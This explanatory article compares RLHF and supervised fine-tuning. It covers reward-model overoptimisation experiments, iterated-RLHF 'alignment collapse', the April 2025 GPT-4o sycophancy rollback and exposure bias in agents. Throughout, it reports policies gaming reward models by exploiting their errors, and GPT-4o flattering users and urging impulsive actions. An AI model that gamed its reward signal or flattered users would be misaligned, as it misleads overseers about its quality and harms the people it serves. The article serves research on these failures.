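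An invented example shows how a poor judge can still help. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations are correct, as are 70% of the model's alternatives, and the errors are independent. When exactly one of the two is correct, the judge picks it 65% of the time. After one round, 72% of the chosen answers are correct. Even a judge who tossed a coin would raise the share from 60% to 65%, because the model's answers are correct more often than the demonstrations. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the model learned from the demonstrations and repeats some of their errors.

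With unreliable supervision, label refinement improved on the first SFT model in all three kinds of task and did better than DPO. Each new model could differ a lot from the previous one because no penalty kept them close. Ye and colleagues then repeated the comparison with real people, who wrote and compared answers to general instructions under time pressure. Label refinement again outperformed both SFT and DPO.

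The experiments didn't include PPO with a separate reward model, so the failure may not extend to every form of RLHF. But in these experiments, comparisons helped a model exceed its demonstrators without reinforcement learning, by supplying better answers to imitate. When the judge was reliable, DPO also worked, and refinement was unnecessary.

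## What goes wrong when the policy moves beyond the reward model's training data?

Unreliable judges, like those in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, mislead a policy from the first update. A fixed reward model can also start out accurate and become less accurate as the policy trains. Its training data compares answers from an earlier policy, often the SFT model, and each update makes the current policy's answers less like those.

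Closed-loop training therefore moves part of the distribution mismatch from the policy to the reward model, which trains on one policy's answers but has to score another's.

Suppose contractors compared explanations of the Moon landing for a six-year-old, all 30 to 80 words long, and usually preferred the longer one because it contained more information. A reward model could learn from this that longer answers are better, which would mostly be true for answers of that length. If the policy then starts writing 400-word explanations, they will score even higher, although they are too long to hold a six-year-old's attention. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, they had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

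### Why training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so the highest-scoring answers include a disproportionate share of overrated ones. The reward model's errors would mostly cancel out if they fell on the policy's answers at random, but training favors the answers whose scores are too high.

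Gao and colleagues work out a simple case. Let an answer's score be its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The average true quality of answers that score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors have the same variance as the quality, an answer that scores 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. If they have a quarter of that variance, it has a true quality of 1.6 on average. In both cases, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so errors of this kind waste some of the training but don't make the policy worse.

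Quality falls only if something else happens, such as the reward model's errors growing as the policy leaves the training data. The length example works this way. Gao and colleagues call the two cases regressional and extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### The gold-model experiment

Overoptimisation is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality levels off or falls. Measuring it with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against a proxy and checked the results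 with the gold model.

They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, so it depends only on $n$. Two simple curves fitted the gold scores, measured from the initial policy's average:

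$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The second curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$.

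The following table uses invented coefficients for best-of-$n$, with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.25.

| Answers drawn, $n$ | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first ten answers. Drawing more than 147 makes the chosen answer worse, and at 24 million the improvement is gone. A developer who saw only the proxy's scores would not notice the decline, because those scores keep rising.

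Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then found that it predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Single questions are messier than the averages. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-$n$ with a 12-million-parameter proxy picked these answers:

| $n$ | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
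| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled to explore a deposit | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scores the tornado far above the sponge, the riddle's correct answer. The gold model, which serves as the ground truth in this experiment, is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge.

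Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, so they were more robust to optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many different comparisons did. A larger policy gained less from the training because it started better, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

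Reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

The experiment leaves out a second source of error, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Human labels may differ from what people want, for example when a contractor picks the answer that only looks right. In the experiment, the gold model defines the right answer, so its labels can't be wrong in this way, and the curves describe only how well a proxy matches the gold model.

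### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they argue that the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

On this account, moving further than about $\log M$ from the initial policy brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, so a thousand times as much human work would raise the best achievable improvement by about 41%.

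They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80% and a straight line 57%. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy show steeply diminishing returns without determining the exact formula. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the best fit.

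Aouad and colleagues' proof assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models generalise to other answers, so the theory may be too pessimistic. The experiments used only best-of-$n$ and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers. The rule has not yet been tested with human preferences or with a policy that is being trained.

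### Staying close with a KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts and needs no new labels, but it also holds the policy back from real improvements.

Gao and colleagues found that penalizing the policy's distance from the initial policy gave no better trade-off than stopping training early. At any given distance, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. The proxy score was higher with a penalty, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

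Stopping early works only if the developer knows when to stop. The reward model's score doesn't show this, because it keeps rising after the actual quality of the answers has peaked. Casper and colleagues point out that overoptimisation is hard to detect during training without labelled examples of the kinds of answers the policy is now producing. Someone therefore has to judge some of the new answers, even if no reward model is trained on those judgements.

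### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on the results. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes doing this with weekly batches of comparisons. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of answers from the latest chat model, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike its training data.

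Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total improvement is

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the improvement from training a policy on a single reward model peaks at 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, then falls to zero at a distance of 7.4. If the policy covers the same 7.4 in four rounds, the formula gives an improvement of 5.1.

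That is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add together. It also implies that the improvement grows without limit as rounds are added, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. They had not tested it by running several rounds. Even under the formula's assumptions, each doubling of the number of rounds adds only the same amount of improvement and doesn't reduce the ordinary noise reflected in $\alpha$.

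The cost is more human work, and training has to wait for the new labels between rounds.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Some methods retrain the reward model without collecting new human labels. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) describes a method that refines the reward model on unlabelled samples from the latest policy.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) keeps the original comparisons but changes how much each one counts. Suppose contractors compared 80 pairs of short explanations, always preferring the longer one, and 20 pairs of long explanations, always preferring the shorter one. A reward model that can learn only "longer is better" or "shorter is better" will learn the first, which is right 80% of the time. Once the policy writes only long explanations,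 that rule is wrong every time. If each long pair counted eight times, the long pairs would outweigh the short ones by 160 to 80, and the retrained reward model would learn "shorter is better" instead.

The weight for a pair is the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the SFT model:

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

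If the policy has become four times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of eight. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It matters because the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, so making it more accurate on some answers can make it less accurate on others. A reward model that could learn both rules about length would need no weights, given enough data.

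Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also reset the KL penalty so that it measured distance from the latest policy instead of the SFT model. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the comparisons and to measure how often the final answers beat reference answers.

| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | With corrected reward models |
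|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvements are large for summaries and small for the chatbot task. The win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano rather than the gold model. The paper's own version of reward learning on policy, which adds synthetic labels, did worse than standard RLHF on three of the four tasks tested.

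It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard RLHF won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Resetting the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model produced a win rate of 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's gain. The remaining four points are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

The correction in these experiments was also much weaker than the theory calls for. Importance weights can vary wildly for long answers, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 and limited them in another way too. The power turns a weight of eight into 1.002 and a weight of a million into 1.014. The probability of a whole answer can change by much more than a factor of a million, so the weights were not all equal.

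The method requires the SFT model's probability for every answer in the data, so it can't use comparisons from unknown sources. It also provides no evidence about kinds of answers that contractors never compared.

### When retraining reinforces the errors

Fresh comparisons do supply that evidence, but the policy determines which answers people get to compare. Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model overrates can become more common in the data, while features that it underrates disappear. For example, if every explanation runs to 400 words, people never get to compare a short one and can't show that they would prefer it.

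Ideally, repeated retraining would lead to a reward model that stays the same when it is retrained on answers from the policy it was used to train. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) takes this idea of stability from research on predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. Its analysis does not guarantee that training reaches this point quickly, because PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy.

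Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, trace the problem to something that standard training ignores. They treat RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the policy's answers. Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters, $\phi^*$ the reward model's parameters after that retraining, and $J$ the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. The full effect of a change in the policy is then

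$$\nabla_\theta F=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}}+\underbrace{\left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{parameter steering}}$$

The first term is the change in score if the reward model stays fixed. The second is the change from altering the next reward model. PPO computes only the first term, so training doesn't account for the policy's influence on the next reward model through the data.

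Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the second term can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits a blind spot and retraining on the resulting answers makes the blind spot worse. Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts an approximation of the missing term back. In its simplest form, an answer with score $r$ and true quality $U$ gets the adjusted reward

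$$r-c\,(r-U),\qquad c=\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction and $\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$ measures how easily retraining would change this answer's score. Suppose one answer scores 8 but is worth 5, while another scores 6 but is worth 7. With $c$ at 0.6 for both, their adjusted rewards are 6.2 and 6.6, so the better answer now wins. An overrated answer loses reward because honest labels would soon lower its score anyway.

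But a developer who knew $U$ would have little need for a reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a version that uses the last retraining to estimate the error. If an answer's score has just fallen, this version treats the answer as overrated and lowers its reward further.

They tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another copy of the model standing in for human judges. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight answers and trained on the one with the highest adjusted reward. The finished policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, and a larger model compared their answers. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the judge's preferences beat standard RLHF 63% of the time, and the version without access beat it 55% of the time. Almost half of the second version's comparisons were ties.

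The first result is partly unfair to standard RLHF, which couldn't use the judge to choose among answers. The second is more relevant to real training, and it is modest. Both win rates show only that FPO did better, not that standard training had collapsed. The clearest collapse came in a small simulation, where the standard policy approached the best action and then drifted away from it. Collapse was most likely there when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward, and a larger reward model helped considerably. In the Llama experiment, the researchers trained only the reward model's final layer, which also limited its capacity to adapt. Their theory assumes that retraining always has a single best outcome, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

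FPO takes the judges' preferences as the truth. If people consistently prefer flattering answers, the correction pushes the policy towards flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

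OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a later, more specific statement on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

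OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not describe the primary reward signal, give the weight of each signal, or report the effect of removing one, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

It is also unclear whether this was overoptimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured. In their experiment, the proxy mispredicted the gold model's scores. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of real users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. If the new reward signal predicted that users would approve, that prediction may have been correct. The case fits better with a source of error that their experiment leaves out, the difference between what people rate highly and what is good for them.

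That would also limit how much fresh comparisons could have helped. The trial collected new human feedback on the new model's own answers, and that feedback supported the release. Expert testers gave a better warning, as some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model because the user results were positive. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests, and that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release even when user trials look good.

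## Which goal matters more in deployed models?

There is an argument that RLHF improves models mostly by correcting exposure bias, and it works by elimination:

1. A model can become better than its demonstrators only if the reward model is accurate and the demonstrations are clearly worse than the best possible answers.
2. Reward models are often not accurate enough, since policies learn to exploit their errors.
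3. Companies take great care over demonstrations, which leaves little room for improvement.
4. Meta plotted reward scores for successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, its 2023 chatbot, and a version trained only on demonstrations already scored nearly as high as the versions with RLHF.

Much of what RLHF adds may therefore come from training the model on text it generates. This is only a possibility, and each step of the argument for it has weaknesses.

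### Accurate rewards and weak demonstrations

The opening premise turns the D-REX theorem's guarantee into a requirement, although a learner that misses the theorem's conditions may still beat its demonstrators.

Reward models are also more accurate on some comparisons than on others. In *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators recorded how much better their preferred answer was, and the researchers checked how often the helpfulness reward model scored that answer higher.

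| Annotator's verdict on the preferred answer | Reward model agreed |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

This pattern gives the argument some support. An answer that goes wrong halfway is usually much worse than one that doesn't, and the reward model correctly ranks most pairs that differ this much. It does little better than chance when two answers are similar, although a policy may need such distinctions to surpass careful human writers. But a wrong choice between similar answers does little harm, and even 54.7% accuracy provides a useful signal over many prompts if the errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

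Exploitation of the reward model is a danger, but Meta kept collecting comparisons and trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat. Its researchers also scored the models with a second reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign that the scores from their own reward models had drifted away from human preferences. Still, Llama 2-Chat did less well with human raters than with automatic judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. On a different set of prompts, people preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat 36% of the time, called 31.5% of the comparisons ties and preferred ChatGPT in the rest.

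The premise about careful demonstrations fits Meta's practice well. The company set aside millions of examples from other sources and used 27,540 higher-quality ones instead, which notably improved the results. Its researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's answers and found that the model's were "often competitive".

However, this finding counts against the argument's conclusion. The SFT model wrote those answers by continuing its own text, so any damage from exposure bias was already in them. If they were about as good as the demonstrations, RLHF had little damage to repair, and any large improvement had to go beyond the demonstrations. The check was small and informal, but it led Meta to shift effort from demonstrations to comparisons. Meta eventually collected 1.4 million comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration.

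### What the Llama 2 figure can show

The scores in Meta's figure come from a reward model, not people. RLHF trains a policy to raise such scores, so the RLHF versions had an advantage that might not reflect better answers.

The figure could also understate the improvement, because it pools scores from many prompts. Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of three, and RLHF adds one point on every prompt. The two curves would share 87% of their area, but by the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the RLHF answer 73% of the time.

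Another curve in the figure, labelled "Mix", lies far below the others. It is more likely to be an SFT model trained on a different set of demonstrations than the pretrained model, because Meta's caption describes a shift "from SFT models towards RLHF". If so, the large gap shows how much open-loop training can gain from better demonstrations, rather than how much SFT improves on the pretrained model.

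Even an accurate measure of the gap between SFT and RLHF would not show what caused the improvement. Meta's early method makes practice on the model's own text a doubtful explanation. Until the fourth RLHF version, Meta didn't use PPO. Instead, the largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the next version learned to imitate it, as in SFT. The smaller models learned from the largest model's selected answers. They didn't practice on their own text at this stage, so any improvement came from having better answers to copy.

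### Meta's case for exceeding the demonstrations

Meta's researchers credit RLHF with enabling the model to surpass its annotators. Many had expected to prefer human demonstrations, which give feedback on every token, but they found reinforcement learning highly effective for its cost.

One argument is that SFT teaches the model to reproduce annotators' bad answers along with their good ones, while a reward model soon learns to give the bad ones low scores. The figure supports this, since the lowest-scoring answers gradually disappear from one version to the next.

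That improvement doesn't require the model to write anything new. Suppose ten explanations of the Moon landing score 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 out of ten. Dropping the two worst raises the average from 6 to about 6.6, but the highest score is still 9.

The researchers also make a bolder claim. They argue that a model can try ways of writing that even the best annotators would not think of, and that people can still judge the results, just as people who can't paint can appreciate a painting. They suggest that RLHF fundamentally drives language models' superior writing, but their evidence is thin. They cite work in which language models beat human annotators at certain tasks, but those results don't show which stage of training was responsible. The figure isn't conclusive either, because it compares models with one another and not with the best human answers.

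### Why the gains are hard to attribute

Suppose judges score a set of demonstrations at an average of 70 points out of 100, the SFT model's answers at 60, and the RLHF model's answers at 75. Of the 15 points RLHF added, the first 10 bring the model up to the level of the demonstrations and the other 5 take it past them.

We can't attribute all ten to exposure bias, because an SFT model also makes ordinary imitation errors, which have nothing to do with who wrote the prefix. For example, it might choose words too hard for a six-year-old even when it continues a perfect human opening. The 60 points don't show how much of the shortfall comes from such errors.

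The remaining five points are no easier to interpret. RLHF might have left exposure bias untouched and improved the model's choices by 15 points everywhere, or it might have improved them by more but made the model worse at something else. Training works the same way above and below the demonstrators' score of 70, which is just a convenient dividing line.

To separate the causes, researchers need to control the prefix. They could take the first half of an answer from a person or from the SFT model, have each model write the second half, and ask judges to grade only that half. The scores below are invented.

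| Who writes the second half | After a human opening | After an SFT model's opening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| RLHF model, if it mainly learned to cope with model-written text | 67 | 66 | 1 |
| RLHF model, if it mainly learned to write better | 75 | 69 | 6 |

In the middle row, nearly all the improvement appears after openings written by the SFT model, as expected if RLHF corrected exposure bias. In the bottom row, the model improves equally after both kinds of opening.

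The test needs a human baseline too, because a bad opening is harder for anyone to continue. If people also lost four points when they continued the SFT model's openings, only two of the six points the SFT model lost would be due to exposure bias. RLHF may also help by making bad openings rarer, which a test with fixed openings would miss. To measure that, the researchers could have the SFT model continue openings written by the RLHF model.

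### What RLHF changes in use

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-16 sampling on a now-dated 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-16 is a partial control for the effect of practice on the model's own text, because it uses a reward model but never trains the policy on that text. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with reference answers.

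On Reddit summaries, best-of-16 beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT. The order was the same on news articles, a kind of text the models had not trained on. For short summaries, a reward model could therefore produce the whole improvement without any closed-loop training. This doesn't rule out exposure bias, because picking the best of 16 answers also discards answers in which an early mistake led to more mistakes.

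When the models followed instructions instead, RLHF beat best-of-16. Its advantage over SFT was especially large on instructions with several steps that build on one another, where practice should matter most. But these instructions were also the least like the training data, so RLHF may have just worked better on unfamiliar prompts. On easier changes of task, RLHF's performance dropped about as much as SFT's, or slightly more. Kirk and colleagues didn't investigate why RLHF beat best-of-16 on this test but lost to it on the other.

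Later work suggests that SFT generalises poorly partly because of its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks when the training prompts were varied and the demonstrations included reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) also found that SFT could generalise better, given a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of generated attempts.

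Combining SFT with reinforcement learning can still work best. In *X-Reasoner* (2025), SFT raised a model's score on medical exam questions from 50.5% to 61.9%, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 57.8%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 64.9%. The three methods ranked in the same order on a different set of health questions and on questions with images. Exam questions have right answers, though, so this result is weaker evidence about training on human preferences.

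Theory doesn't yet explain the difference between RLHF and SFT. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the generalisation error of an RLHF policy that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover the relevant features. It concerns only RLHF, so it can't show an advantage over SFT.

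RLHF also made the output less varied. For each of 500 posts, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries from each model, and the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. This is evidence that RLHF does more than correct exposure bias, because a model that only got better at imitating people would stay about as varied as they are. Training for a high score can reduce that variety by favoring a few kinds of answer.

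A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although it should have kept the policy closer to the SFT model. But Meta's researchers found that Llama 2-Chat converged on one response to factual questions while keeping more of its variety on creative prompts, which is roughly what a user would want.

RLHF may not inevitably cause this loss of variety either. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a modified method that, compared with PPO, increased the variety of summaries by an average of 18% and 14% for two small Llama models. SFT also affects variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished answers, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

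### Imitation and invented facts

Yoav Goldberg (2023), a language processing researcher, considers three arguments for reinforcement learning, the last of which doesn't fit neatly under either goal. The first is that imitation penalises a model for wording a good answer differently from the demonstrator, which he didn't find convincing. The second is that imitation gives only positive examples, while reinforcement learning can also give negative feedback on wrong answers. The third, which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, is that imitation can teach a model to assert things it hasn't learned.

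Suppose a contractor answers "Michael Collins" to the question of who stayed in orbit during the first Moon landing. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, SFT teaches it to use it. If it didn't, SFT still trains it to produce the name. The model might memorise only this one answer, which does little harm. But if it generalises, it learns to answer questions that ask for a name with a plausible one, whether or not it has learned the right one. Developers can't remove the harmful examples because they don't know which facts the model learned in pretraining.

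In reinforcement learning the model gives its own answer, and an invented name should usually get a low score. Goldberg suggests giving a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. If these rewards are 1, 0 and −3, guessing has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing would always be the better choice. The model may never say "I don't know" on its own, so Goldberg proposes first teaching it to with some demonstrations. It might then say it too often, a problem he left open.

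The invented name comes from a difference between what the contractor knows and what the model knows. The demonstration is correct, and exposure bias isn't the cause, because the name can be the first word of the answer, before the model has any text of its own to continue. In the example with scores of 60, 70 and 75, inventions like this would account for some of the ten points between 60 and 70, and training on the model's own answers could recover those points even if exposure bias did no harm.

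Goldberg's argument, which he calls provable, works only if the scorer can recognise an invented answer. Contractors may not check every name, and a reward model trained on their choices may reward confidence instead. ChatGPT and GPT-4 justified wrong answers with false claims even after RLHF. Chaudhari and colleagues also note that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may damage this. In a well-calibrated model, answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Poor calibration makes it harder for a model to abstain at the right times. Kirk and colleagues say Goldberg's explanation still needs experimental testing.

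His proposal for cheaper feedback would also be a useful experiment. The model writes an answer, and another model scores how closely its meaning matches a human-written one. The first model trains on its own text, but an answer that matches the demonstration gets the maximum score, so there is no reward for exceeding it. If this training raised the SFT model's score from 60 to 69, nine of the 15 points gained through RLHF would be achievable without a target better than the demonstrations. Those nine points would still combine the effects of reducing exposure bias, invented facts and other imitation errors. The experiment with human and model openings could help separate them.

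### Long conversations and agents

An agent that writes 300 tokens in each of 80 turns has already written 23,700 tokens when it begins the last turn. Self-conditioning can therefore have a much larger effect there than in a two-sentence answer.

RLHF doesn't automatically teach a model to follow an instruction throughout a long conversation. When a user told Meta's early RLHF models to play a character throughout a conversation, the models tended to stop after a few turns. Meta fixed this with extra fine-tuning. It attached the instruction to every user message and had the latest RLHF model write the replies. It then deleted the instruction from all messages but the first and trained on the result. After this training, the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns. The method used replies the model had written, but it didn't depend on a reward for recovering from mistakes.

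Lauffer and colleagues describe two ways a coding agent's earlier steps can lead it into unfamiliar situations. The agent changes the files it is working on, and it reads its own earlier reasoning and actions before each new step. Their student models often got into loops, reading file after file in small pieces. Some of these runs still produced a working fix and so passed a test of the final code, but training on them could badly damage the model. The researchers had to remove runs in which the agent repeated an identical action three times in a row or issued at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. A single reward for the whole task has the same weakness, because it can reinforce bad habits in runs that happen to succeed.

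The 2026 studies of agents don't all point to exposure bias. The failed-tool-call experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can improve recovery, but the agents in *PivotOPD* usually failed even when they restarted just before their first wrong turn. They seem to have lacked a skill that practice in recovering from mistakes wouldn't necessarily teach.

Much of the training for agentic tasks is no longer RLHF. The RLHF Book describes preference training as mostly about style and subtle preferences that are hard to measure. A coding agent can instead practise over many turns with unit tests as its reward. Exposure bias may therefore be the more serious problem for agents but a weaker reason to use RLHF on them, because another method that trains the model on its own outputs can address it.

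Exceeding the demonstrations matters more when answers are short and people can judge them better than they can write them. A 40-word condolence note is too short for many errors to accumulate, and no unit test can check whether it is kind. Many contractors who couldn't write an excellent one on request could still choose the best of four.
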